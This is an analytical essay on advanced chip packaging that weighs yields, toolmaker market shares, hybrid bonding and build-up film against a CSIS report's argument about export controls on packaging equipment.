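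*Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hou, Lee and colleagues, reports how much test packages 91 millimetres square warped. A version with a lid warped by 65 µm at room temperature and about 150 µm at 240°C, roughly the temperature at which solder melts. A version with a stiffening ring stayed within 200 µm at room temperature and 120 µm at 240°C. The engineers considered these good results for such large packages, although they tested only a few mechanical samples. By comparison, neighbouring bumps between an ordinary interposer and its substrate are only 90–130 µm apart.

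Large interposers are also hard to make. A lithography machine can expose about 830 square millimetres at once, an area engineers call one reticle. Hu and colleagues explain that TSMC made a 2,500-square-millimetre silicon interposer using four masks, each printing part of the pattern, and that wires have to meet where the exposures join. A 30-centimetre wafer has room for at most 28 interposers of that size, so each defect can waste a large piece of silicon. In CoWoS-L, TSMC reduces this loss by using small silicon bridges that it can test beforehand, but the test package contained more than ten bridges, and a machine had to put each one in the right place.

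### How losses multiply

Bad bonds compound in the same way as faulty dies. If a package needs ten bonds and each succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of packages are good. If each succeeds 95% of the time, about 60% are. With enough processors and memory for 10,000 packages, a manufacturer would finish about 9,000 at the higher success rate and 6,000 at the lower. If it could not buy more memory, the lower rate would reduce its output by a third, even if bonding machines were cheap and plentiful.

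Individual joints must be even more reliable. An 800-square-millimetre die covered with bumps at a pitch of 40 µm would have 500,000 of them. For every joint to work on 99% of such dies, no more than about one joint in 50 million could fail. Designers ease this requirement by using many bumps in parallel to supply power and by adding spare connections for data.

In August 2026 Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said that packages with 5.5-reticle interposers (about 4,600 square millimetres) consistently yielded more than 98% and in some cases 99%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). If such a package needs ten bonds, each must succeed at least 99.8% of the time to reach a 98% yield, even if nothing else goes wrong. Intel's EMIB-T, a rival process that connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate, had reportedly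 reached about 90%, as Focus Taiwan noted in May 2026. The two companies may count losses differently, but taken at face value, the figures mean that Intel was scrapping at least five times as large a share of its packages as TSMC, despite its long experience of making chips at the nanometre scale.

Larger packages will leave less room for error. TSMC plans to start producing a 14-reticle version of CoWoS with 20 HBM stacks in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan. At a 99% success rate per stack, attaching the memory alone would ruin 18% of the packages.

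This evidence shows that advanced packaging is hard to do well, but it counts for less against Whitney and colleagues' claim, which is about how hard the *tools* are to develop. Many of the problems in a large package come from its materials, temperatures and layout, and a manufacturer can sometimes change these so that ordinary machines are good enough. Hou and colleagues did this in their test packages. They estimated that existing equipment could attach an interposer 65 millimetres long to a substrate, but that attaching one of 75–85 millimetres would become a bottleneck. So they added wiring layers that spread the connections out before they reached the substrate, to a pitch of 400–500 µm that conventional assembly tools could handle. A government that restricted those tools would be restricting common machines, while the knowledge of how to use them stayed with TSMC's engineers.

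### Where the scale premise holds

The scale premise fits most of the back half of the line well. Building a dicing saw, a resin dispenser, a moulding press or a machine for attaching modules to substrates does not require working anywhere near the limits of physics. The same is true of bump plating and of lithography for interposer wiring, where the technology is decades old. These machines still have to be reliable, and a factory may need a long time to get good results from a new supplier's equipment, but the dimensions they work at give a fair idea of how hard they are to design.

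The premise is only partly right for TSV equipment. The holes are about a thousand times as wide as the features that EUV prints, but width is a poor guide to how hard it is to etch a straight hole nine times as deep as it is wide, or to fill it without a void. But makers of motion sensors have long used deep silicon etching, so toolmakers did not have to invent it for AI chips.

Wafer thinning and temporary bonding are harder than their micrometre dimensions suggest. Keeping a wafer's thickness even to 3 µm across 30 centimetres means limiting the error to one part in 100,000 of the wafer's width, in a sheet of silicon that can break under its own stresses. Temporary bonding has to hold that sheet flat through grinding and heating, then release it without damage.

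The premise applies less to die placement as pitches shrink. At a 40 µm pitch, the tolerance is demanding but still far looser than a fab's. Direct copper bonding at 6 µm and below requires surfaces that are extremely flat, extremely clean and precisely aligned. Ho (2026), in *Behind CoWoS (part 2)*, reports that TSMC, Samsung and Intel are bringing advanced fab capabilities into packaging. As they do, the fact that a tool is used in the back end becomes a less reliable guide to how hard it would be to copy.

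## Who makes the tools and why suppliers are dispersed

Whitney and colleagues describe most packaging equipment as widely available. That could mean that many firms sell a tool, that Chinese buyers can get it without an export licence, or that Chinese firms make it themselves. A tool may meet only one of these descriptions. For instance, Chinese packaging companies can generally buy Japanese wafer grinders without a licence, but one company dominates the world market for them, and its Chinese competitors are only starting to ship their own.

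### The suppliers, tool by tool

Much of the public data comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, 2021) lists the main makers of dozens of tool types and China's share of each market as of 2019. CSET has since updated many of the shares to 2024, using revenue figures that companies reported to the research firm TechInsights. The table combines both sets of data with some newer estimates.

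| Tool | Leading makers outside China | Market shares | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSV etching and deposition | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% of all fabrication-type tools for packaging (2024) | AMEC, Naura, Piotech |
| Packaging lithography | Canon, Nikon, Ushio (Japan); Onto, Veeco (US); Kulicke & Soffa (Singapore); ASML (Netherlands) | Top five firms over 75% (2025) | SMEE, makers of direct-imaging machines |
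| Copper plating | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Grand Plastic (Taiwan) | China 0% (2019) | Naura |
| Temporary bonding | EV Group (Austria); SUSS MicroTec (Germany); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | – | Kingsemi |
| Grinding and dicing | Disco, Accretech (Japan) | Disco 60–70% (2025); China 8.6% of dicing (2019) | Hwatsing, Longhill |
| Ordinary die placement | Besi (Netherlands); ASMPT (Singapore); Fasford, Canon (Japan) | Besi 40% (company figure, 2024); China 35.3%, counting ASMPT (2019) | Hoson, Jiafeng, DIAS Automation |
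| Moulding | Towa (Japan); ASMPT (Singapore); Besi (Netherlands); Hanmi (South Korea) | China 19.1%, counting ASMPT (2019) | Trinity Tech, Grand Tec |
| Inspection of wafers during packaging | Camtek (Israel); Onto (US) | China 0% (2019) | None in 2019 |

Licences seldom stop Chinese packaging firms from importing the saws, placement machines and moulding presses in the table, because country-wide controls concentrate on fabrication. The main exception is TSV equipment, because US rules specifically cover some of it. American toolmakers would still need a licence to sell to Huawei and other companies on the Entity List. Germany, South Korea and Israel, where SUSS, Hanmi and Camtek are based, had no controls comparable to the American ones as of 2024, according to Whitney and colleagues.

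Chinese firms have made progress in TSV etching and deposition, where they could build on machines they already made for fabs. CSET found that China's share of etching and cleaning tools for packaging rose by ten percentage points between 2019 and 2024, thanks to AMEC and Naura. In deposition tools for packaging, China passed Japan to become the second-largest supplier, though it is still far behind the United States. The Chinese broker Kaiyuan Securities (开源证券, 2025) lists 2.5D packaging among the uses of AMEC's deep-silicon etchers.

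Packaging lithography has the longest list of foreign sellers. MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Advanced Packaging Lithography System Market Research Report 2026* puts the market at just $265 million in 2025. Silicon Semiconductor's *Veeco announces 35 million in advanced packaging lithography system orders* reports that Veeco had more than $35 million of orders, mostly from recent quarters and due for delivery that year, which would be about 13% of the market. *i-line Tools Regain Strategic Importance* (Rao, 2025) reports that ASML, Canon and Nikon are competing harder in i-line, an older kind of lithography, because of demand from packaging.

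China is weaker in packaging lithography, where its share fell by two percentage points between 2019 and 2024. One Chinese company sells direct-imaging machines, which draw a pattern on the wafer without a mask. In a 2026 draft prospectus on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's filings website, it reported 16 packaging customers and counted only one other Chinese firm with commercial machines of this kind for advanced packaging.

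In 2019, Khan found that plating machines had few suppliers, all of them American or Taiwanese. ACM Research, which is headquartered in California but operates mostly in Shanghai, now also sells plating machines for packaging. Temporary bonding machines come mainly from European and Japanese firms, although Kingsemi, a Chinese maker of coating tools, has also developed some.

Grinding and dicing tools are the clearest exception to the claim that many firms sell packaging tools. Morningstar's *Disco Corp*, an investor profile, estimates that Disco held 60–70% of the market in 2025, and its main rival, Accretech, is also Japanese. Chinese saws can already replace Disco's for LEDs, simple power components and power-management chips, according to the Chinese market-research site Guanyan (观研报告网). JCET and two other big Chinese packaging firms have started trying them on production lines. But the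 Chinese saws remain well behind for processors, and their makers still import the best spindles and lasers.

Several Chinese companies make die-placement and moulding tools, but China's market share in both depends on whether ASMPT counts as Chinese. Khan counted the company, then called ASM Pacific, as Chinese because it was based in Hong Kong. Yole Group's *Back-end semiconductor equipment* places ASMPT's headquarters in Singapore. The classification makes a large difference in the small market for integrated assembly machines, where Khan gave China a 97.6% share and listed ASMPT as the only Chinese maker.

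Whitney and colleagues also call ASMPT a Singaporean company, yet they argue that China has a larger share of the market for packaging equipment than for other chipmaking tools. Khan's report, which they use to map suppliers, attributes China's strength in assembly tools particularly to ASMPT. If ASMPT isn't counted as Chinese, their argument about Chinese suppliers is weaker, especially because CSET found that China's share of conventional assembly and packaging tools had fallen since 2019.

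Inspection tools had the fewest alternative suppliers in 2019. Khan called the machines that check wafers during packaging a chokepoint for China, since American and Israeli firms sold nearly all of them. Demand has since grown much larger. According to StatementDog's *Onto Innovation Inc. (ONTO) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of the company's earnings call, Onto reported an order of more than $200 million from a single packaging company in the second quarter of 2026. That is about as much as the world spent on this kind of inspection equipment in 2019.

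### Measuring how dispersed the suppliers are

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten firms of equal size score 1,000. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Market | Main shares | Index |
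|---|---|---|
| All back-end equipment (2023) | Disco 20%, Besi 11%, ASMPT 9%, Kulicke & Soffa 8%, Semes 5% | 690–920 |
| Packaging lithography (2025) | Top five over 75% | At least 1,125 |
| Grinding and dicing (2025) | Disco about 65% | 4,200–5,500 |
| All lithography (2024) | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 6,400–6,550 |
| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | 10,000 |

Disco's share of grinding and dicing is 65% at the middle of Morningstar's range, which alone contributes 65² = 4,225. The remaining 35% adds at most 35² = 1,225 if one rival has all of it, and very little if many firms share it.

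For packaging lithography, the index is at least 1,125, its value if the top five firms have equal shares (5 × 15²). If instead the leader has 30%, the next four have 15%, 12%, 10% and 8%, and five small firms share the rest equally, the index is about 1,560. In both cases, the market is much less concentrated than grinding and dicing.

The score for all back-end equipment, which comes from Yole Group's market shares, makes the industry look extremely competitive because it combines tools that cannot replace one another. A packaging plant that needs a grinder, for example, cannot use a moulding press instead. Disco has about two-thirds of the market for the tools it makes, but only a fifth of the whole market because it does not make most types of tool.

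Market shares by country matter as well as shares by firm. Disco and Accretech are both Japanese, so if they together held 90% of the grinding and dicing market, Japan alone would contribute 8,100 to a concentration index by country, compared with a total of about 6,530 for lithography. The 90% is an assumption, but it fits Khan's estimate that Chinese firms had 8.6% of the dicing market in 2019.

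The fabrication-type tools that packaging lines use are also concentrated by country:

65² + 15² + 7² ≈ 4,500

The American share of these packaging tools rose from about 37% in 2019 to 65% in 2024, the largest gain CSET found for any country in any equipment segment. In ordinary fabrication, American firms supply 61% of deposition tools, 60% of polishing tools and 59% of dry etching tools. Their share of the packaging versions is therefore at least as large as their share of the tools those versions derive from, which contradicts the premise that packaging suppliers are more diverse.

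Sales of these tools grew by 111% in 2024, according to TechInsights' *Wafer Fabrication Equipment for Advanced Packaging grows 111% in 2024*. AI probably accounts for much of that growth, and American firms seem to have captured most of it. The premise was therefore more accurate in 2019, the year Khan's data cover, than when Whitney and colleagues published in late 2024.

These shares are an imperfect guide to export controls because the Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes the CSET data, assigns each company to the country of its ultimate parent, wherever it builds its machines. Mattson Technology, a US-based toolmaker that the state-backed Beijing E-Town bought in 2016, therefore counts as Chinese, although US export rules apply to anything it ships from the United States.

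The index's other weakness is that it reflects only present sales. The dicing and EUV lithography markets are both very concentrated. But a chipmaker without Disco's saws could try a Chinese saw or cut the wafer with a laser or plasma, while EUV has no comparable substitute.

### Why most packaging tools have several makers

Packaging was the first part of chipmaking that American companies moved abroad on a large scale. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Silicon Valley chipmaker, opened an assembly plant in Hong Kong in the early 1960s, when workers wired chips by hand under microscopes. Competitors set up plants in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. Whitney and colleagues explain that chipmakers outsourced much of their packaging to specialists, often in low-wage countries, because it earned lower margins than fabrication.

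Some toolmakers started near these customers, and others moved closer to them. ASMPT began in Hong Kong, while Kulicke & Soffa began in Pennsylvania and now has its headquarters in Singapore. Packaging companies had thin margins, so they also had good reason to try cheaper toolmakers.

Most packaging tools are cheap compared with the tools in a fab. The world spent $265 million on packaging lithography in 2025, less than the price of one of ASML's most expensive EUV machines. Yole Group's *Advanced packaging is the engine driving back‑end equipment growth* estimates that sales of all back-end equipment came to $6.9 billion in 2025, well under half the $18.5 billion that chipmakers spent on dry etching tools alone in 2024. A company can enter such a market without spending billions on research.

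Small markets can also end up with very few suppliers, because sales may not repay the cost of developing a rival machine. In 2019, sales were about $290 million for plating tools and about $200 million for tools that inspect packaging wafers, and Khan named only two or three makers of each. Guanyan reports that a packaging plant usually takes one or two years to validate a new dicing saw and is reluctant to switch, which also protects established suppliers.

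Many of the tools are older or adapted fabrication machines, so their makers don't have to design them from scratch. This has helped Chinese firms, whose gains in packaging have come mostly in the same kinds of equipment as their gains in fabrication. It has also helped Applied Materials and Lam Research, which started with far larger market shares. Adapting fabrication tools therefore lets more firms make packaging equipment, but it doesn't necessarily distribute sales more widely.

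Demand for packaging tools is also spread across industries, and much of it still comes from makers of phones, cars, sensors and industrial equipment. In 2024, while AI companies urgently sought advanced packaging, ASE was using only about 60% of its capacity in some conventional segments. Yole Group recorded that sales of back-end equipment fell from $1.4 billion in the first quarter to $1.29 billion in the second.

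A toolmaker can therefore survive, and improve its machines, without any AI customers. Chinese firms have done this in deposition. In 2019 they had 1.8% of the deposition market but 13.2% of the part that serves sensors, disk drives, advanced packaging and other products that aren't ordinary chips, according to Khan. By 2024 China was the leading supplier in that part of the market.

But fewer firms can serve AI chipmakers than can serve phone and LED makers. The difference is clearest in dicing, where Chinese saws are good enough for LEDs but not yet for large processors. The same may prove true of thinning. Yole expects sales of thinning equipment to grow from $582 million in 2025 to $845 million in 2030 as very thin dies become more common, and says that accuracy and stress management constrain these machines.

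### China's share of packaging work

China is much stronger at packaging chips than at making the tools to do it. Whitney and colleagues put its share of the value added in assembly, test and packaging at 38% in 2022, citing the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024). They also report that China had 28% of the world's plants in 2021. That count includes foreign-owned plants, since American chipmakers such as Intel and Onsemi also package chips there.

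Four of the world's ten largest OSATs by 2024 revenue were Chinese-owned, according to CSET. These figures don't separate advanced packaging from conventional packaging, so they are poor evidence of how many AI chips China could package. China's share of packaging may shrink, because other governments are trying to attract packaging plants. The Semiconductor Industry Association notes that leading companies are building packaging capacity close to new fabs in the United States and Europe.

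These plants benefit Chinese toolmakers mainly by giving them a large home market. CSET suggests that Chinese OSATs may be buying more domestic tools, which would help explain China's gains in packaging equipment. But this is a guess, because the data do not show where each sale took place.

### Chinese toolmakers in 2026

Chinese firms supplied only 3.2% of the world's chip equipment by value in 2023, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, but they are growing quickly at home. Lin and Rasgon (2026) estimate in *China Semicap* that China met 21% of its own demand for wafer fabrication equipment in 2025, up from 16% a year earlier.

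Three of the leading firms are now expanding in packaging. Naura makes many kinds of fabrication equipment, AMEC specialises in etching, and Hwatsing in polishing. *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (Park 박, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article from September, describes how far their new machines had progressed. The table also uses CSET's data and *华海清科（688120）*, a May report on Hwatsing by the brokerage analysts Fang and Dong (方 and 董, 2026).

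| Company | Already in customers' hands | Launched or first shipped in 2026 | Under customer validation | In development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | Etching and deposition tools for packaging | TSV plating machine; tools for panel-level packaging | – | – |
| AMEC | TSV etchers | – | Plasma dicing machine | Tool that deposits metal under solder bumps |
| Hwatsing | Polishing machines for HBM production | Grinder for advanced memory | Grinding and dicing tools | – |

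Panel-level packaging builds packages on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. Naura has announced two hybrid bonders. AMEC's dicing machine cuts wafers with plasma, so the company can use what it knows about etching instead of matching Disco's blades.

The new machines are at very different stages of adoption. Hwatsing's polishers are on the HBM lines of major Chinese memory makers, but its new grinder had only just first shipped. If validation takes as long for AMEC's plasma dicing machine as it does for a saw, customers may not use it in volume until 2027 or 2028. Naura has launched a plating machine, but Park does not report any customers using it.

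AMEC aims to cover at least 70% of the types of equipment that advanced packaging needs within five years, through its own research and by buying other companies. Even if it succeeds, its machines will have to compete with foreign ones that Chinese plants already know. One cracked die can ruin a whole package, so a cheaper saw could easily cost a plant more than it saved, and plants have good reason to keep buying from Disco while they can. A licence requirement would force them to try Chinese machines, which would give Chinese toolmakers the customers and production experience they now lack.

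## Hybrid bonding and other steps with few suppliers

Whitney and colleagues make a large exception to their own argument for hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon without solder. Their premises about suppliers and scale don't fit it well. Only one company's machines are in volume production for the harder version of the process, and every version needs surfaces flat to within a few nanometres. It is unclear how many AI chips need hybrid bonding, and a control on a step that manufacturers can skip achieves little.

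### How hybrid bonding works

Solder tolerates small assembly errors because, when it melts, it fills small gaps between two surfaces and its surface tension pulls a slightly misplaced die into line. But solder bumps take up space, and bumps that are too close together can merge when they melt.

Hybrid bonding does without them. Each surface consists of an insulator, usually a compound such as silicon dioxide, with flat copper pads set into it. Insulator bonds to insulator and copper to copper, hence the name. The process has five main steps:

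1. A polishing machine smooths the insulator until its roughness is well below a nanometre, and leaves the copper pads a few nanometres lower than the insulator around them.
2. A plasma activates both surfaces so that they will bond readily, and a rinse leaves them covered with groups of oxygen and hydrogen atoms.
3. A bonding machine finds alignment marks on the two pieces and lines them up.
4. The machine brings the pieces together at room temperature. The insulators stick wherever they touch, and the contact spreads outward, pushing out the air.
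5. An oven heats the joined pieces, typically to 200–400°C. The weak bonds between the insulators become strong ones, and the copper expands until the pads meet and fuse.

The last step leaves little room for error in the first. Copper expands by about 17 parts per million for each degree of warming, and silicon dioxide hardly expands at all. For a pad 1 µm (1,000 nm) deep that warms by 300 degrees:

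1,000 nm × 300 × 0.000017 ≈ 5 nm

Two facing pads can therefore close a gap of roughly 10 nm, or somewhat more because the insulator stops the copper from spreading sideways. If the polisher left each pad 10 nm below the insulator's surface, the gap would be 20 nm and many pads would not connect. Pads that stick up are just as bad because they hold the insulators apart. A 30-centimetre wafer covered at a pitch of 6 µm would have nearly two billion pads.

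Dust is the other major difficulty. A particle 1 µm across might do no harm between solder bumps, but it can keep two stiff wafers apart over an area several millimetres wide.

### Whole wafers or single dies

A manufacturer can bond two whole wafers and cut them up afterwards, or cut up one wafer first and bond its dies one by one onto the other. The first method, wafer-to-wafer bonding, is easier because the machine aligns the wafers only once and cutting comes after bonding. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *ASML Is Building a Hybrid Bonding Tool* that makers of image sensors and of 3D NAND (flash memory with cells stacked in layers) already use it in volume. They expect makers of DRAM, the kind of memory inside HBM, to be next.

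Wafer-to-wafer bonding requires the dies on both wafers to be the same size. The manufacturer also cannot leave out faulty dies. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work and the faults fall at random, 81% of two-layer stacks will work, but only 43% of eight-layer stacks will.

Die-to-wafer bonding avoids both problems, so it suits processors that combine dies of different sizes. But it is slower, because the machine has to pick up and align each die separately, and harder to keep clean, because dicing produces particles. Zhang and colleagues put its maximum throughput in current applications at about one wafer an hour, which keeps the cost per die high.

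| | Wafer-to-wafer | Die-to-wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Once per pair of wafers | Once per die |
| Faulty dies | End up in the stack | Manufacturer can leave them out |
| Volume products | Image sensors, 3D NAND | AMD and Intel processors |
| Pitch in production | A few µm or less | About 6 µm at TSMC |
| Accuracy that toolmakers advertise | About 50 nm | About 100 nm |
| Main toolmakers | EV Group (Austria), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Besi (Netherlands) |

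TSMC plans to reduce the pitch of its die-stacking process, SoIC, from 6 µm to 4.5 µm by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). If the tolerance stays at one fortieth of the pitch, it will tighten from 150 nm to about 110 nm. The premise that packaging works in micrometres is therefore true of the spacing between connections, but not of the precision the machines need.

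Even so, an alignment tolerance of 100 nm is more than a hundred times looser than the overlay of the best EUV machines, and a bonder needs nothing like EUV's light source or mirrors. Building a hybrid bonder is a hard engineering problem, but a much easier one than building an EUV machine.

### Besi and its challengers

In 2024 Whitney and colleagues cited company data that gave Besi 74% of the world market for "advanced die placement". That category includes machines for other processes, so the figure is not Besi's share of the hybrid bonding market. According to Zhang and colleagues, in October 2026 Besi was the only supplier with die-to-wafer hybrid bonding machines in volume production, and all its rivals were trying to get a first machine qualified. By that measure, the market was as concentrated as the one for EUV lithography machines.

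Besi's new orders for machines of all kinds almost doubled from a year earlier to €342.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Chip company Besi sees order intake rise sharply*).

Besi's bonder handles only part of the process. Applied Materials, an American company that is strong in depositing films and preparing wafer surfaces, supplies much of the rest. It has worked with Besi since 2020, and in April 2025 it announced that it had bought 9% of the Dutch firm's shares (Applied Materials, 2025). That October the two companies unveiled Kinex, a system that cleans the dies, aligns them, bonds them to the wafer and inspects the result. 권 (2026), in *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열*, explains that doing all this in one system reduces the contamination and misalignment that build up when dies move between separate machines.

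In October 2026 Applied Materials agreed to raise its stake in Besi to about 20%, as Euronews' *Dutch chip firm Besi jumps as Applied Materials moves to double stake* (2026) reports. The deal depends on a US antitrust review. Applied says it does not intend to go above 20% or seek a seat on Besi's board, according to secwatch.observer's *Applied Materials to lift Besi stake to ~20% via accelerated share purchase* (2026).

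Owning a fifth of Besi does not bring Besi's machines under US export rules, which depend on where goods come from and what goes into them. Washington can probably control Kinex more easily, since part of it is Applied's own technology. When the CSIS report advised against new packaging controls, Applied, one of the report's two funders, had already been developing hybrid bonding tools with Besi for four years.

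ASML may become Besi's most serious rival. It has announced nothing, but Zhang and colleagues found 27 families of bonding patents that it filed between December 2022 and November 2024, most of them for die-to-wafer machines. In the design they describe, each die rides on its own holder around a track, passing stations for inspection, cleaning, plasma activation and measurement. At the last station, the machine lifts the wafer to meet the die. Zhang and colleagues think ASML could do better than existing machines on alignment and particles, because it has solved similar problems in lithography, but they also list problems it still has to solve, including keeping the whole track clean. Hsiao (2026) reports in *ASML patents point to a hybrid bonder* that other makers of front-end equipment are entering the market too.

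If ASML succeeds, chipmakers will have a second supplier, but it will be in the same country as the first. South Korean companies could make more difference to export controls:

- Hanwha Semitech finished developing its second hybrid bonder in February 2026 and has been seeking customer evaluations since the first half of the year.
- Hanmi planned to show the prototype of its second-generation machine by the end of 2026, and to open a factory just for hybrid bonders in the first half of 2027.
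- SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, presented work in July on an integrated system that covers the process from plasma treatment to inspection.

None of these machines was in volume production by October, but they suggest that Besi's monopoly could end within a few years. A government that wanted to control die-to-wafer bonders would then have to deal with suppliers in at least two countries, and possibly three if either of the Singapore-based competitors that Whitney and colleagues name, ASMPT and Kulicke & Soffa, also succeeds.

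### Which chips need hybrid bonding

Nvidia's H200 does not use hybrid bonding to join its processor to its memory or to stack the memory dies. Solder bumps do both jobs. The process is common in other products:

| Product | How the stacked dies join | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD processors with 3D V-Cache | Hybrid bonding | In volume since 2022 |
| AMD MI300 AI accelerators | Hybrid bonding between processor dies | In volume since about 2023 |
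| Intel Clearwater Forest server processor | Hybrid bonding | Shipping since the first half of 2026 |
| HBM up to and including HBM4 | Solder bumps | In production without hybrid bonding |
| HBM4E with 16 memory dies | Undecided | Possible first use in HBM |
| HBM5 and later | Undecided | Forecasts differ |

AMD used hybrid bonding in its MI300 AI chip, but Nvidia built the leading AI accelerators of the same period without it. A Chinese firm that lost access to die-to-wafer bonders could not copy AMD's design exactly, but could still put large dies side by side on an interposer.

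Memory was expected to change this. HBM stacks have a maximum height, and every layer of bumps uses some of it. If each layer added 15 µm, the bumps in a stack of 16 memory dies would take up 240 µm, and hybrid bonding would save nearly all of that. Manufacturers could use the height to add more dies, or to make each one thicker and easier to handle. The direct copper connections would also carry data faster and use less power.

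JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, raised the height limit, which was cheaper than switching to hybrid bonding. Even an extra 80 µm gives each of 16 layers another 5 µm, which may be enough for a manufacturer to keep using microbumps. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* reports that JEDEC's decision made hybrid bonding unnecessary for HBM4. It describes the switch as postponed rather than cancelled, and attributes the delay to process cost and yield.

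Forecasts of when HBM will need hybrid bonding have moved later. In July 2026, TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* named the 16-die version of HBM4E as the earliest likely product. 권 reports that the head of SEMES's research institute said the same month that serious use would come after HBM5, even though SEMES is developing hybrid bonding machines and would benefit from earlier demand. Zhang and colleagues think HBM makers will not adopt die-to-wafer hybrid bonding before 2029, if at all.

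AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a guest commentary in an online magazine on AI policy, reports that China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, was producing second-generation HBM in early 2026 and developing HBM3. Other companies make both generations with bumps, so losing access to hybrid bonders would not hold back that work, although it could stop CXMT from reaching later generations.

Chinese processor makers may need hybrid bonding sooner. Export controls keep them from shrinking transistors as far as TSMC can, so stacking dies more densely is one of the few ways they can still narrow the gap. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* that Huawei has turned this approach into what it calls its Tau scaling law. The technology, which Nvidia treats as optional, could therefore become necessary for at least Huawei's best processors.

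### Thermocompression bonders

Today's HBM depends on a different machine, the thermocompression bonder, which presses each memory die onto the one below and heats the bumps until they join. Samsung and SK Hynix both considered hybrid bonding for HBM4 but stayed with thermocompression, according to TrendForce.

South Korean toolmakers have a strong position in thermocompression bonders because they work closely with the world's two largest HBM producers. Hanmi counts SK Hynix and Micron among its main customers. Hanwha Semitech has also supplied SK Hynix with bonders for HBM, and Samsung has an in-house toolmaker, SEMES. ASMPT, Kulicke & Soffa and Besi make these bonders too, so a buyer who could not get a Korean machine would have other suppliers to try.

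A control on these machines would affect a step that current HBM production needs, which a control on hybrid bonders would not. But it would have to cover companies in several countries, and the process has tolerances of about a micrometre, much looser than those of hybrid bonding. Chinese firms already make ordinary die-placement machines, so they would have related experience to build on, although HBM also requires careful control of heat and pressure on very thin dies.

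Makers of HBM bonders can also move into other kinds of packaging. 권 reports that in September 2026 Hanmi shipped the first unit of a new bonder for AI processors, aimed at TSMC's CoWoS and Intel's EMIB. Counting only the firms that currently sell a given machine will therefore underestimate the number of potential suppliers.

### Substrates and their insulating film

Advanced substrates are the other exception that Whitney and colleagues allow. To make a package substrate, the fine circuit board underneath the dies, a manufacturer starts with a stiff core and presses a thin insulating film onto each side. After the film hardens, a laser drills tiny holes in it, and a plating bath fills the holes and forms the copper wiring on top. The manufacturer then repeats the process with another film. A substrate for a large AI chip can have a dozen or more of these build-up layers.

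Nearly all the film comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company best known for food seasonings, which developed it in the 1990s from its work in amino-acid chemistry. The film is a chokepoint that does not come from a complicated machine. It has to insulate well, stick to copper, drill cleanly and expand by the right amount when heated. Other firms, including Japan's Sekisui Chemical, sell or are developing similar films, but a substrate maker that switches has to test the whole package again, because a small difference in expansion can warp it.

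Unlike hybrid bonding, build-up film is now needed in almost every leading AI package. A factory can stockpile bonders and run them for years, but film gets used up and keeps for only a limited time, even in cold storage. On the narrow question of whether a buyer could do without the supplier, film is therefore a stronger counterexample than Besi's bonder.

Ajinomoto's film also goes into processors for ordinary PCs, servers and network equipment, so a country-wide licence requirement would disrupt far more trade than one on a few dozen specialised machines. Ajinomoto would lose sales unrelated to AI, and buyers with few other choices would turn to Chinese materials companies. The film needs years of testing, but making it doesn't require exotic equipment.

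Substrate makers themselves are less concentrated. According to Whitney and colleagues, companies in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea earn 88% of the world's advanced substrate revenue. The leading Taiwanese firms are Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, and the Chinese challengers include Shennan Circuits and Access.

Those companies make package substrates, but the CSIS report describes advanced substrates as materials such as gallium arsenide, gallium nitride and silicon carbide. Those are wafer materials for making chips, not package substrates. The report's main evidence that China is replacing foreign suppliers of "advanced substrates" is its rapid growth in silicon carbide, a market Wolfspeed had dominated. That growth is not evidence that Shennan Circuits can match Unimicron, or that anyone in China can replace Ajinomoto's film. The report's claim that substrates are hard to acquire may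 well be right for AI chips, but the silicon carbide example does not test it.

### The case for controlling hybrid bonding tools

In December 2024, the United States restricted HBM and the equipment for making it, but the rules did not target hybrid bonding tools. AI Frontiers argues that this left a gap, because it expects these tools to be critical for future generations of HBM. It recommends that the United States consider restricting the companies that make them, along with makers of machines for plasma dicing and for overlay metrology, which measures how well one layer of dies lines up with another.

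The proposal is much narrower than the broad packaging controls that Whitney and colleagues argue against, and the facts about suppliers support it. Besi has no rival in volume production of die-to-wafer bonding, though it is a Dutch company, so a US rule would depend heavily on the Dutch government. Plasma dicing is a weaker target because AMEC's machine is already under customer validation in China.

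The most obvious objection to controlling hybrid bonding is that Chinese companies already have experience with it. Whitney and colleagues report that in 2022 the flash-memory maker YMTC became the first company to produce a chip with more than 200 layers. The chip had 232 layers and used an architecture called Xtacking, in which YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then joins the two by hybrid bonding. Whitney and colleagues also report that the Jasminer X4, a Chinese chip for mining cryptocurrency, was the first commercial product to use hybrid bonding to stack a processor on DRAM.

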